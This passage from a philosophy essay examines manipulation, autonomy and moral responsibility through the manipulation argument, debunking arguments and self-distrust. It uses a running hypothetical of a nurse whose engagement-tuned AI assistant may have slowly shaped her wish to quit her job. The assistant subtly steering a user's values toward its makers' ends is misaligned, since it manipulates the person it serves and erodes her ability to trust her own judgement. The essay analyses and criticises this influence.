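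Dworkin had already added a historical condition, which he called procedural independence. It requires that a person did not come to identify with her motives through manipulation, deception or similar interference. This condition is sensible but may be circular. Anyone who explains why manipulation is wrong by its effect on autonomy can't also define autonomy as the absence of manipulation. Dworkin could instead list the bad influences, such as hypnosis, but he would still have to say what they have in common.

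John Christman avoids the list by asking how the person would respond to her own history. In 1991 he proposed that a desire is autonomous if she didn't resist its development, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her reflection must also be unimpaired and free of self-deception. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the motive if she reflected on how it arose. If Lena read all six months of her conversations and still embraced the wish, her reaction would be poor evidence about whether the assistant caused it, but for Christman it would be a reason to call the wish hers even if the assistant did cause it.

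But Lena would be judging the history with the values it gave her. Christman therefore requires that her reflection not be the product of distorting influences, and six months of remarks about how tiring company is might be such an influence. To find out, we would have to examine the history of her reflection as well as the history of her wish, which raises a problem much like Frankfurt's regress.

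Mele's historical condition depends less on the person's reaction. De Marco (2022) explains in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing* that, for Mele, a person has an attitude inauthentically if she is compelled to have it. In the central cases, she acquired the attitude in a way that bypassed her capacities for assessing and revising her values, she is now practically unable to give it up, and she didn't arrange the bypassing herself. This last requirement excludes, for example, a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove her taste for cigarettes.

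### First values

A person can assess her values only by using other values, and nobody chooses their first ones. Before Lena could assess anything, she had learned to like praise, to dislike shouting, and to share her family's idea of a respectable job. If a value is hers only when she has approved it using earlier values of her own, then her first values were not hers, and neither were any later values she based on them.

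Some philosophers accept a conclusion of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) uses the name "impossibilism" for the view that beings like us can't have free will, whatever the laws of nature are like, and lists Galen Strawson among its defenders. But a standard of ownership that nobody could meet wouldn't help Lena's sister, because it would count against Lena's love of nursing as much as against her wish to leave.

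Mele's condition avoids this result because it doesn't require people to have chosen their values. A small child has no developed capacities for anyone to bypass, so an ordinary upbringing isn't compulsion. The disadvantage is that a thoroughly sinister upbringing may not be compulsion either. The founders of Walden Two, for example, could say that they never bypassed anyone's judgement, because they started with children too young to have developed any.

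People seem to care about a person's early history, even when it has left them able to reason. Watson discussed Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with extreme callousness. A newspaper article later described Harris's life, which had consisted almost entirely of abuse, youth detention and prison. Watson observed that learning about this history makes us ambivalent about blaming Harris, though he didn't claim that it left Harris incapable of responsible action.

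A motive can also be a problem for autonomy even if the person acquired it in an unobjectionable way. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss "old Pat", a 70-year-old grandfather who believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. He acquired this belief authentically half a century ago, and it fits with all his other values. His son's children are flourishing although their parents are unmarried, but Pat can't reconsider the belief. Niker and colleagues conclude that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's values in response to new experience.

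This condition concerns what a person can do with a motive now, so an implanted motive might meet it when an inherited one doesn't. If Lena works from home for a winter, finds it miserable and can change her mind, she is in a better position than Pat, wherever her wish came from.

### The manipulation argument

Compatibilists hold that people could be free and responsible even in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything they do. Their opponents, incompatibilists, use stories about implanted values in this argument:

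1. The victim of a certain kind of manipulation is not responsible for what she does as a result.
2. She does not differ, in any way that matters to responsibility, from an ordinary person in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary people in a deterministic world are not responsible for what they do either.

Derk Pereboom defends the second premise with four stories about Professor Plum, who kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

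- Neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning directly, moment by moment, using something like radio control.
- Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then leave him alone.
- Plum's family and community train him to be equally selfish when he is too young to prevent it.
- Plum grows up normally in a deterministic world and turns out equally selfish.

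In all four stories, Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. No irresistible desire drives him, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons in a stable and sane way, and he is generally able to regulate his behaviour by moral reasons. Pereboom expects us to excuse Plum in the first story. He then argues that no two consecutive stories differ in a relevant way, so we should excuse Plum in the fourth as well. According to Pereboom, the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

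Mele uses the case of Ernie to make the same kind of argument, but in this case no one interferes with the person during his life. Like the goddess in Deery and Nahmias's example, Diana plans an action thirty years ahead. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can assemble a zygote that will grow into Ernie, the man who performs the action. He grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled, and he does what she planned because he has judged it best.

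In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) quotes Mele's defence of the argument's second premise. Mele imagines a universe in which a zygote identical to the one made by a goddess forms in the normal way, and Ernie lives exactly the same life. Ernie has no say in either universe over the zygote, the laws of nature or the rest of the world at the time. It is hard to see how his responsibility could depend on whether the goddess or blind forces put the atoms together.

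Kearns replies with a dilemma about why Ernie is supposed to be unfree. If the manipulation is part of the reason, then ordinary people, whom nobody manipulated, differ from Ernie in a way that matters, and the second premise is false. If determinism alone is the reason, the first premise will persuade only people who already think determinism rules out freedom.

An incompatibilist could answer that the manipulation helps us see the problem but isn't part of it. Pereboom takes this approach from Spinoza, who thought that people believe they are free because they are ignorant of the causes of their desires. When the cause is a manipulator, we can't overlook it. But our verdicts don't seem to depend on determinism, which makes this answer less convincing. Suppose there had been a small chance that Sally would faint just before deciding to kill her neighbour. Her decision would then not have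 been determined, yet most people who excuse her would still do so.

### The hard-line reply

Hard-line replies reject the argument's first premise. Frankfurt's is the most uncompromising, and McKenna defends a more cautious version. He begins with the fourth Plum, who feels guilt and pride, resents insults and had a normal childhood. Someone with an open mind about determinism shouldn't yet have decided whether this Plum is responsible. McKenna then uses Pereboom's own claim that there is no relevant difference between one story and the next. If it is unclear whether the fourth Plum is responsible, it is also unclear whether the third is, and so on back to the first.

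Suppose a reader starts out 95% confident that Plum isn't responsible in Pereboom's first case and 50% confident that he isn't responsible in the fourth. If Pereboom convinces her that the two cases are alike, she has to change at least one of those numbers, but the similarity doesn't determine which.

Pereboom replies that an undecided person should look for considerations that would settle the question, and that the first two stories provide them because our reactions to them are clearer. McKenna grants that these stories have some force, but argues that real lives count as evidence too. He describes Ann, whose childhood was shaped by a parent's slow death during the brutal early years of chemotherapy. She came to think that nobody should squander life, and she regards this history as a source of her autonomy rather than a threat to it. Nomy Arpaly gives other examples of people profoundly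 changed by a religious conversion or the birth of a child, without having planned to change. We normally still treat such people as responsible.

Pereboom concedes that Ann's case counts against his view, although he can still admire how she lives. Mele objects that people in real cases often have a chance to accept or reject the change, but McKenna thinks many don't. This disagreement bears on Lena's case, since she had six months to object to what was happening but perhaps no occasion when she would have thought to.

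### Two soft-line replies

People who give soft-line replies accept that the victim isn't responsible but reject the second premise, so they have to find a difference between her and an ordinary person. One proposed difference is the manipulator's role. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, discuss Gideon Yaffe's version of this proposal, which is unusual because it concerns slow manipulation by ordinary human beings.

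In Yaffe's example, someone confines a child to a dark room from an early age to make him docile, so that he will never help to overthrow a certain monarch. A second child suffers the same confinement through misfortune. If the second child began to show some spirit, he would grow up less docile, but the first child's captor would notice such a change and act to reverse it. Yaffe concludes that manipulation leaves its victim with fewer possible lives than an equally harmful accident would. Deery and Nahmias take a related view, ranking causes by how well their effects survive disturbance.

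The standard rejoinder is the case of Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm over her house gives her much the same murderous values overnight. She too kills a neighbour. No one manipulated her, but many people excuse her just as readily. Some defenders of manipulator-focused views accept that Natalie is responsible. Xiaofei Liu takes this view of a similar case, in which random signals from a machine that nobody designed form Plum's character.

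De Marco and Cyr raise two further problems for Yaffe. First, the psychologists who altered Sally might die as soon as they finish, leaving nobody to correct her if she begins to recover her old values, yet she seems no more responsible than if they had lived. Yaffe's explanation might survive if the manipulator were powerful enough to have planned for such recoveries in advance. Second, suppose a neuroscientist monitors a man named Frank and would intervene if he were about to make the wrong choice, but Frank makes the right choice without help. Many philosophers hold Frank responsible, although the neuroscientist left him no alternative. So the presence of someone who would correct a person isn't enough to excuse that person.

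Bypassing views locate the difference in the victim. They excuse both Sally and Natalie, because their new values came to them without engaging their capacity to assess, endorse or change them. The standard rejoinder is the case of Ernie, who developed his values in the normal way after Diana had finished her work, which she did before he had any capacities to bypass.

| Case | Cause of the person's values | Manipulator-focused views | Bypassing views |
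|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Psychologists, overnight | Not responsible | Not responsible |
| Natalie | A storm, overnight | Usually responsible | Not responsible |
| Ernie | A goddess, before birth | Not fully responsible | No reason to excuse him |

One could combine the two views to excuse all three, but then the explanation would be different for Natalie and Ernie. McKenna also worries about soft-line replies in general, because an opponent can rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever condition the compatibilist says she fails to meet. He therefore advises compatibilists to revise the story themselves and take the hard line from the start.

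Buckareff offers a different soft-line reply in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that direct control of the kind in Pereboom's first story prevents Plum from exercising intentional agency at all. This may be right about Plum, but his argument hardly applies to Lena, who wrote her own resignation letter after thinking it over.

### Responsible for the action, doubtful about the motive

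John Martin Fischer suggests that people who excuse manipulated agents are confusing responsibility with autonomy. According to De Marco and Cyr, he thinks our intuitions about these agents concern their autonomy, and that a person can be responsible without being autonomous. If so, a compatibilist can take the hard line that manipulated agents are responsible and still say that their autonomy is impaired.

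To apply the distinction to Lena, suppose she leaves without notice and two colleagues have to work through Christmas to cover her shifts. They can reasonably blame her, because she knew how short-staffed the ward was and could have waited until January. "The assistant made me want to leave" is a poor excuse for not waiting. Her sister's worry remains, because Lena can be fully to blame for how she left and still have acted on a wish that isn't her own.

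De Marco makes a similar point about Mele's theory, which is that someone who can't get rid of an attitude may still be able to resist acting on it, so an inauthentic motive need not excuse the action. Mele gives the example of Carl, who has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about one time in twenty. Carl's responsibility for eating the snacks doesn't seem to depend on whether the urges came from the messages or arose in the usual way.

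There are also positions between full responsibility and none. McKenna has argued that a person whose values someone else changed in adulthood is as responsible as anyone for what she then does, but is responsible for fewer things, because she isn't responsible for the character she acts from. Taylor Cyr argues that in some such cases compatibilists should say she is less responsible for the action itself. McKenna's distinction seems to fit Lena's case better, since her colleagues are complaining about what she did in December, while her sister is asking how she came to want it.

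### Six months instead of one night

Of the standard cases, the closest to Lena's is probably Beth's, in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019). Beth is a talented student with friends and hobbies. Her professor wants her to study all the time and, when he can't persuade her, has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school and less about everything else. To her surprise, she wants to skip a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons for going and for studying, and stays home to study. Beth still has her old concerns, but they now count for less. Lena's may have changed in the same way, though her change was slow and came about through conversation.

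Mele's latest condition on responsibility explicitly concerns sudden change. On this condition, a person is not directly responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Very recent bypassing, to which she didn't consent and for which she isn't responsible, suddenly and radically transformed them and made the action attractive.
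- As a result, either she can't bring herself to act otherwise, or she can do so only because of other values that the bypassing gave her.

This doesn't excuse Lena, whose old values never ruled out working from home and whose new ones took six months to form. But it doesn't follow that she is responsible, because Mele describes only one set of circumstances in which people are not. Suppose the psychologists in his example had visited Sally every night for six months, each time making her very slightly less troubled by cruelty. Her transformation would no longer be sudden, but I doubt that many people who excuse Sally in the original example would blame her in this one.

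If that is right, speed matters only because it affects a person's opportunity to respond. A sudden change leaves her none, while a slow change gives her many, though these are worth little if she doesn't notice anything and judges each small step by values that earlier steps have already altered. In the slow version of her case, Sally had no real opportunity to respond. Lena had more, since the assistant influenced her through remarks that she could read, question and laugh at, but how much more depends on how the remarks worked. Facts about sleep and shift work would have engaged her judgement. But if the assistant rewarded her with warmth whenever she mentioned an evening alone, it may have partly bypassed her judgement, even though she read every word.

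Yaffe's account applies more directly, because he had prolonged influence in mind. On his view, we should ask which changes in Lena the assistant would have corrected. Its makers tuned it to increase conversation time, so it would presumably have reacted if she had begun to talk less, but not if she had begun to enjoy the ward again. It therefore tended to close off only lives that left little time for it. She could still have become a contented ward nurse who talked to it after every shift. Yaffe also requires that the manipulator would usually succeed in bringing the victim back, but Lena could have deleted the app in ten seconds. She might never have wanted to, though, and the tuning could be part of the reason. Both soft-line views thus support Lena's sister only in part.

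### Buss's challenge

Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their victims' ability to choose, and usually rely on it. Someone who flatters a colleague into taking over his shift needs her to decide to take it. Second, an autonomous person might accept some manipulative influence. Buss's main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation and which might not develop without it.

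Her critics can reply to the first part that autonomy involves more than making a choice. Someone with false beliefs may fail to achieve their own ends, which plausibly reduces their autonomy even if their values and reasoning are intact. The critics can reply to the second part by denying that the manipulation people would accept in courtship is wrongful.

The reply about false beliefs works best for deception about means. A nurse who resigns because a recruiter lied about the pay doesn't get the income she wanted. But if the assistant gave Lena a new end and only true beliefs about how to pursue it, she may get exactly what she now wants. Buss's argument is therefore hardest to answer by pointing to a frustrated aim when the influence is upstream. To say that Lena has lost autonomy, Buss's critics need a historical account on which the new end isn't fully hers. Buss's observation that the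 victim still makes her own choice is also least reassuring in such cases, since nobody doubted that Lena chose to resign.

The example of romance helps the assistant's makers less than it may seem to. People who flirt generally know what the other person is doing, and they can do the same in return. Lena may have known that the company wanted her to keep talking, but she had no comparable way to influence the company.

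The entry also describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that gives her new career options and better habits of self-criticism. The manipulation may have reduced her autonomy when she enrolled but increased it over her life as a whole. The same might be true of Lena if the assistant's influence eventually made her more willing to question what she wanted, including what she wanted from the assistant. But an assistant tuned for conversation time has no particular tendency to produce that result.

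### Sour grapes

Circumstances can shape motives without any manipulator. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that adjusts to what is available. Elster thought that such preferences aren't autonomous when they form without the person's awareness. He distinguished them from preferences that people form by deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Walden Two produces the same adjustment on purpose, by conditioning people to want only what it can give them.

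In a version of Lena's story without the assistant, she asks for day shifts every spring for ten years and the hospital never has any. Eventually she stops wanting to work on a ward and says that hospitals were never really for her. If day shifts became available and her old enthusiasm returned, that would suggest she had only adapted to not having them. If she still preferred to leave, she might have learned something about herself. Elster similarly thought that preferences that merely adapt to someone's options tend to change back when the options do, while those that come from learning usually don't.

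Serene Khader objects to treating adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she discusses women who seem to accept deprivation, for instance by eating less than their husbands and sons. Such a woman may be making a shrewd bargain in a bad situation. Outsiders who conclude that she can't govern herself may also feel entitled to ignore what she says.

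Khader therefore defines the preferences that should concern us mainly by their relation to flourishing. Such a preference is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, and the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing and would not have formed it in better ones. Lena's wish probably doesn't qualify, whether the rota or the assistant produced it, because a nurse can live well doing telephone work. It might qualify if working alone left her isolated and ill.

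If the rota and the assistant changed Lena equally without engaging her judgement, bypassing views would treat them alike, which seems right about how much control she had. But in the rota case, the hospital would rather keep her and gains nothing from her loss of enthusiasm, so nobody would try to stop her if she began to enjoy the ward again. Her sister's complaint that the wish belongs to someone else would make little sense there, even if the wish were no more autonomous than one the assistant had caused.

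## The argument from possible manipulation to self-distrust

Lena could leave open whether her wish is her own and still ask whether to trust it. When she compares jobs, she treats her wish to work alone as a sign that working alone would be good for her, as most people do with a settled wish. One argument that she shouldn't do this has three premises:

1. An optimiser with other ends may have shaped her wish.
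2. If it did, the wish would seem to her just as it does now.
3. If she can't tell whether an optimiser shaped her wish, she isn't justified in treating the wish as pointing to a reason.

So Lena isn't justified in treating her wish for solitude as pointing to a reason. Wanting to leave the ward gives her no support for leaving, though it doesn't follow that the wish is bad or that she ought to stay. But the argument would also apply to many other people. Anyone who watches advertisements or has an ambitious parent could replace the wish for solitude with one of her own motives.

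### Possibility and evidence

The first premise is true of nearly everyone if "may" only means "it is possible that". Lena's neighbour has never used an assistant, but he can't rule out that some company he has never heard of gave him his love of cycling. He also can't completely rule out that his parents adopted him. Neither possibility gives him much reason to change his mind about anything.

Having evidence of manipulation is different from knowing that it is merely possible. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines someone who reads data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people during an experiment and finds the evidence overwhelming. She brings home a puppy for her grandmother, then opens an email from the experimenters. It explains that hidden images in a video had primed half of the participants to read the data in a particular way, and that everyone in that half had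 found that reading compelling. The experimenters can't tell her which half she was in.

The participant can't reasonably reply that pet therapy does work, so luckily nobody primed her. One of the experimenters could reasonably say the same about himself. Someone may once have primed him too, but he has no evidence of it, while she has evidence that there is about a 50% chance she was primed.

Her chance of having been in the primed half is probably even higher than that. If everyone in the primed half found the data compelling but only half of the others did, then two out of three convinced participants were primed. Lena's case similarly depends on the share of people with her wish who have it because of the assistant, which could be high even if the assistant leaves most of its users unchanged.

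Lena's evidence is weaker than the email but much stronger than her neighbour's. She knows that a system tuned for something other than her welfare talked to her every day for six months, and that her wish serves what it was tuned for. Using the invented numbers from earlier, she would put the chance that the assistant shaped her wish at about 40%. The first premise is therefore true in her case in a way that should concern her, whereas for most people and most of their motives it is true only as a bare possibility, like the possibility that they were adopted.

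### Evidence besides the feeling

The premise that a shaped wish would seem just the same is probably true of how the wish feels, since people are poor at detecting the causes of their attitudes by introspection. But the conclusion that Lena can't tell where her wish came from follows only if the feeling is all the evidence she has.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, discusses a pilot who has calculated that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then sees from her altimeter that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs judgement. Hypoxic pilots often feel nothing wrong, and may even feel more relaxed and confident than usual, so she can't check for hypoxia by asking herself whether her calculation seems sound. The altimeter reading should make her much less confident about the fuel, even if she has made no mistake.

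Other evidence can also count in a motive's favour. If Lena found a diary from three years ago in which she planned to leave the ward and work alone, she would have good evidence that the assistant hadn't given her the wish. If the assistant had given it to her, she would feel the same but have no such diary. Without a diary, she can at best combine several weaker signs and arrive at a probability. If "can't tell" means only that she can't be certain, the third premise would rule out trusting almost anything.

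### An Oxford education

In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard, where the distinction's leading critic, W. V. Quine, taught, mostly rejected it. Both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed Cohen, because having gone to Oxford was no reason to think the distinction was sound.

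Nearly everyone's politics, religion and tastes depend on where they grew up. If Lena loves nursing because her aunt took her to the hospital when she was a child, she would probably love something else had her aunt been a baker. A principle of distrusting every motive she might not have had would therefore apply to her love of nursing too.

The third premise fails even though it covers only optimisers, because parents are optimisers too, by the definition that separated Lena's cousin Marek from a thunderstorm. A mother who wants her son to be honest tries praise, then stories, then a week without television, and continues with whatever works. When he resists, she compensates. Parents also have ends of their own, such as a quiet house or a doctor in the family. And children often can't tell which of their values came from their parents.

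Ronald Dworkin's response to the worry was that someone with good reasons for a belief can count it as luck that his upbringing led him to it. But this would let people ignore almost any evidence of their own unreliability. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should become less sure of it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

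Roger White suspects that facts about upbringing give us reason to doubt our beliefs only because of something else, chiefly disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because clever people at Harvard had considered the arguments and rejected his conclusion. Vavova replies that influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed the entire population. This reply especially matters for optimisers with many users. If an assistant made a million people fonder of solitude, each of them would find many others who agreed, but that agreement should not reassure them.

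### Vavova's principle

Vavova proposes the Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim p, she must revise her confidence in p accordingly, insofar as she can. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on p or on the arguments and evidence for p. "Mistaken" includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident as well as being wrong. Vavova adds "insofar as she can" because a person who doesn't know what an influence did to her may have no way to correct for it.

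She rejects a stronger principle, on which a person must revise her confidence in p to the extent that she *lacks* good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken about such matters. The third premise of the argument against Lena has this stronger form, because it makes her wish suspect unless she can show that it isn't. Nobody can meet such a demand for all their beliefs at once. They would need independent grounds for thinking that they aren't brains in vats, and philosophers design vat scenarios to leave no such grounds.

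The defensible version of the third premise is therefore weaker. If Lena has good independent reason to think that an influence has misled her about whether solitude is worth wanting, she should trust her wish less, to that extent. This version normally lets her keep trusting her love of nursing, because a childhood visit to a hospital with an aunt is no reason to think she is wrong about nursing. She would have such a reason if she learned that the aunt had been careful to show her only the good days.

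On Vavova's reading, Cohen had reason to worry. He thought Oxford and Harvard equally good at training philosophers, and since they disagreed, one of them must have misled its students. He would have had less reason to worry if he had known that Quine was irresistibly charismatic and that A. J. Ayer, at Oxford, was a bore, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to believe their teacher regardless of the arguments.

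Lena's independent reason is how the assistant came to behave as it does. Its makers kept whatever lengthened conversations, whether or not it was good for the people having them, while an aunt who encourages a girl to become a nurse usually pays some attention to whether nursing would suit her. That makes the assistant a poor guide to what is worth wanting, but even a poor guide is sometimes right. Suppose Lena's settled wishes point to good reasons 80% of the time when they arise in the ordinary way and 40% of the time when the assistant produced them. If there is a 40% chance that the assistant produced this one, the chance that it points to a good reason is

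$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.64$$

So on these invented figures, she should trust the wish less than she did, but it is still more likely than not to be good.

How an influence worked also matters. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, describes feeling a bit hungry, looking in his fridge and noticing that the bulb had burned out. His hunger had nothing to do with the bulb, but his belief that it had burned out is justified because he looked. Similarly, the assistant might have suggested that Lena record how long she slept, and the record might show four hours after every night shift. Her concern about sleep would then come from the assistant but still be well founded. If the assistant had only sounded pleased whenever she mentioned being tired, she could not defend her concern in this way.

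### Checking the reasons directly

Lena might say that she needn't settle any of this, because she can examine her reasons on their merits. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, illustrates the distinction she would be relying on. If he believes that Tom's baby is a boy, he can explain that he remembers the baby's name is Owen. The memory both helps cause his belief and is his ground for it. "Because you went to Oxford" gives a cause of a belief but not a ground for it. Lena can check the grounds for her wish without settling what caused it. She can look at the rota to see how short-staffed the ward is, ask her doctor about night work, and look up the advice lines' published pay.

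Adam Elga defended a similar view of desires in a talk that Pigliucci (2013), in *The problem with suspiciously formed desires*, describes. He argued that a suspicious source doesn't matter in itself, and that new information gives someone rational grounds to reassess a preference only in these cases:

- It is evidence against a claim on which the preference depends. If an assassin has implanted a taste for drinking whatever glass of water is on a man's desk, the water is probably poisoned.
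- It is evidence that the stated preference differs from the real one. A man who really likes caffeinated coffee might ask for decaf because its cup has an eye-catching picture.
- It is evidence of a conflict with other preferences that should win. A jealous acquaintance urges someone to buy a flashy outfit. He quite likes it, but he would hate to look silly in front of his friends.

On this view, people distrust preferences with suspicious sources because such preferences often have one of these problems. Pigliucci adds that it can be sensible to judge a preference by its source when there is no time to check further. Lena is making one of the largest decisions of her life, so she has reason to take the time.

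Her reply works well for facts, but she can't work out from facts about sleep how much sleep matters compared with the friends she has made on the ward. She has to judge that for herself, and this judgement is what the assistant is most likely to have changed. She could check every fact on her list and still decide differently from how she would have in January, because she now counts an empty flat as an advantage.

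Perhaps no weighting of quiet against company is uniquely correct. Permissivists think the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational, and this seems even more plausible for a choice between two decent ways of living. If so, an assistant that moved Lena from one reasonable weighting to another would not have led her into a mistake, though her sister could still complain about how it did so. Vavova points out that most versions of permissivism leave room for a different worry, that an influence has made someone break her own standards.

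### When the standards may be shaped too

The obvious objection to Lena is that the assistant may have shaped the standards she uses to judge her reasons. Elga addresses this possibility with two versions of Cohen's story. In one, Oxford and Harvard teach the same standards of reasoning, but students at both break them by being too impressed with the local experts. Like the pilot, the Oxford graduate should then become less confident, because he has evidence that he reasoned in a way he himself considers bad. In the other version, the universities teach different standards and their students apply them perfectly. Elga says this graduate has no special reason for doubt. Anyone may wonder whether their standards are wrong, and learning about Oxford's influence only reminds him of a general sceptical problem that he already had.

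Lena's story can go the same two ways. She has always thought that people should hear the case against a big decision before they make it. She may have skipped this step with the assistant, which would give her a reason for doubt by her own standards. Or the assistant may have convinced her that other people's objections are mostly noise, in which case she met the standards she now holds. On Elga's view, Lena has less to worry about in the second case, although the assistant changed her more. The view implies that a thorough enough manipulator would leave its victim with no reason to doubt anything it had done.

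Elga defends this result with the example of Jill, who believes in God. When she and her twin Jack were babies, their parents tossed a coin to decide which of them would get a drug that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive and which would get a drug with the opposite effect. Jill eventually sees the drugs, a video of the coin toss and an old newspaper report. She ought to accept that her considered opinion about God is largely the result of a coin toss. Elga argues that if nobody could reasonably keep an opinion while believing this about it, then no reasonable person could ever learn this about her current judgements, which would be absurd.

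A critic might say that Jill should accept the story and become unsure about God. Elga rules this out by assuming that the treatment also affects how she responds to the news. The assumption keeps the example simple, but it makes Jill unlike Lena, who can still be troubled by what she learns.

Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that ordinary standards of reasoning already count against a theory that treats people's reliability about a subject as an accident, because such reliability is a striking fact that calls for an explanation. So someone who learns that her standards were chosen by a coin toss has a reason, by those same standards, to trust them less. He contrasts a believer who thinks that God gave her the correct standards out of benevolence with one who thinks that God tossed coins to choose among many consistent sets. Neither has independent proof that her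 standards are right, but the second has much more reason to feel uneasy, because she can't explain how she would have ended up with the right ones.

This seems the better account of Lena's position. Her parents wanted her to live well and could see how she was getting on, which would partly explain why the standards they gave her are sensible. Tuning the assistant for conversation time would not explain why the opinions it gave her were right. If her new low opinion of other people's objections came from the assistant, it would be right only by coincidence. If she learned this, she should hold the opinion less firmly, even though it violates none of her present standards.

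The same reasoning can't extend to everything Lena believes. Schechter notes that people may be unable to rationally doubt their most basic rules of reasoning, since it seems impossible to follow a rule if following it means not trusting it, though he leaves the question open. Vavova's principle has a similar limit. If the assistant might have altered all of Lena's beliefs and standards, she would have to set them all aside to assess herself independently, which would leave her nothing to assess herself with. The principle then doesn't require her to revise anything.

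Six months of conversation have almost certainly not done that much. Lena still has her views about honesty and money, her clinical training, and the advice she gave a colleague who nearly resigned two years ago. She can use these to examine the few suspect standards. The rejoinder is therefore strong only if its proponent can name a particular standard and a way the assistant could have changed it. The general claim that any of her standards might be affected is weak.

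### Doubting the doubt

An outsider may also want someone to distrust herself. A gaslighter makes another person doubt her own memory and judgement so that she will rely on his. Suppose Lena's ward manager, who needs her to stay, keeps telling her that she isn't herself lately, that she never used to talk like this, and that the app has got into her head. Lena begins to distrust her wish to leave.

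The argument also applies to Lena's distrust of her wish. The manager, an outsider with other ends, may have shaped that distrust, and it would feel like honest self-criticism whether he did or not. If she can't tell whether he did, the third premise implies that she isn't justified in treating her distrust as pointing to a reason. So the argument undermines her distrust as much as her wish and gives her no way to choose between them. Suspecting the manager doesn't help, because someone else may have shaped that suspicion too. The assistant's makers, for example, might benefit from it, since a nurse who is unsure of her own mind and of her manager may talk to the assistant more.

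In *I can't believe I'm stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which is not very good at tracking the truth, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. Someone who learns that one of her faculties is unreliable should hold the beliefs it gives her less strongly. How much less depends on how unreliable it is and how good her other sources of information are.

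Lena might instead become convinced that she is anti-reliable, meaning that her judgements about her own good are usually the reverse of the truth. If she then concluded that she should leave, she would have to infer that she should stay. But this is also a judgement about her own good, so she would have to reverse it too. According to Egan and Elga, the only stable response is to suspend judgement.

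An assistant tuned to prolong conversations might make Lena unreliable about solitude. But it doesn't tend to make her wrong as such, so she has little reason to think she is anti-reliable. A gaslighter tries to convince his victim of something closer to anti-reliability by telling her that she always gets these things wrong. If he succeeds, she stops judging for herself, and since somebody still has to decide, he offers to do it. Suspending judgement isn't neutral for Lena either, because she will keep turning up for her shifts while she has no opinion, and that is all the manager wants.

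Doubt is more useful when it concerns a specific wish and a specific influence, and when the doubter has some idea of what would settle it. If Lena suspects that six months of warm replies from an app have made company seem tiring, she can delete the app for a while and have dinner with her friends. She can't test the thought that her mind is untrustworthy in the same way, because she would need her mind to interpret the results. It also helps to notice what a doubt leads her to do. A manager who questions her judgment is probably not gaslighting her if he tells her to talk to her sister, her doctor and a few nurses who have left, but he may be if he tells her to leave the decision to him.

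### What metaethics changes

All this assumes that Lena could be mistaken about whether solitude is worth wanting. Whether and how she could be mistaken depends on metaethics, the study of what values are and how anyone could know about them. Realists hold that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. If companionship is good for Lena in this sense, the assistant can lead her away from the truth about value by making her want it less.

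The best-known argument that a cause could do this on a large scale is Sharon Street's Darwinian dilemma. It is a debunking argument, one that says a belief or value deserves less trust because of where it came from. Schechter reconstructs it roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. According to realism, the basic truths about value don't depend on anyone's mind.
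3. There is good scientific reason to think that selection did not favour our ancestors for believing such truths.
4. There are very many possible sets of values, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if ours matched the independent truth.
5. So if realism is true, people are probably hopeless at recognising what is valuable.
6. That conclusion is intolerable, so realism is false.

Street's dilemma gives realists two options. They can accept that selection had no connection with the truth about value, in which case it would be a coincidence if our values were true. Or they can claim that selection favoured true values, which Street argues is a poor scientific explanation. She rejects realism, but she thinks people can keep their values if they stop regarding them as copies of an independent truth.

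Replacing natural selection with the tuning of Lena's assistant gives a similar argument with a more modest conclusion. On a realist view, a wish produced by the tuning would match what is good for her only by luck, but the luck needn't be astonishing. Street compares our values with a vast number of alternatives, while Lena is mainly deciding whether to stay or go, and even a push in a random direction would be right about half the time. Selection also influenced all of our values, so we have no untouched ones to check the others against. Lena can check her wish against the many values she had before the assistant. A realist in her position can therefore keep her realism and rely less on that one wish.

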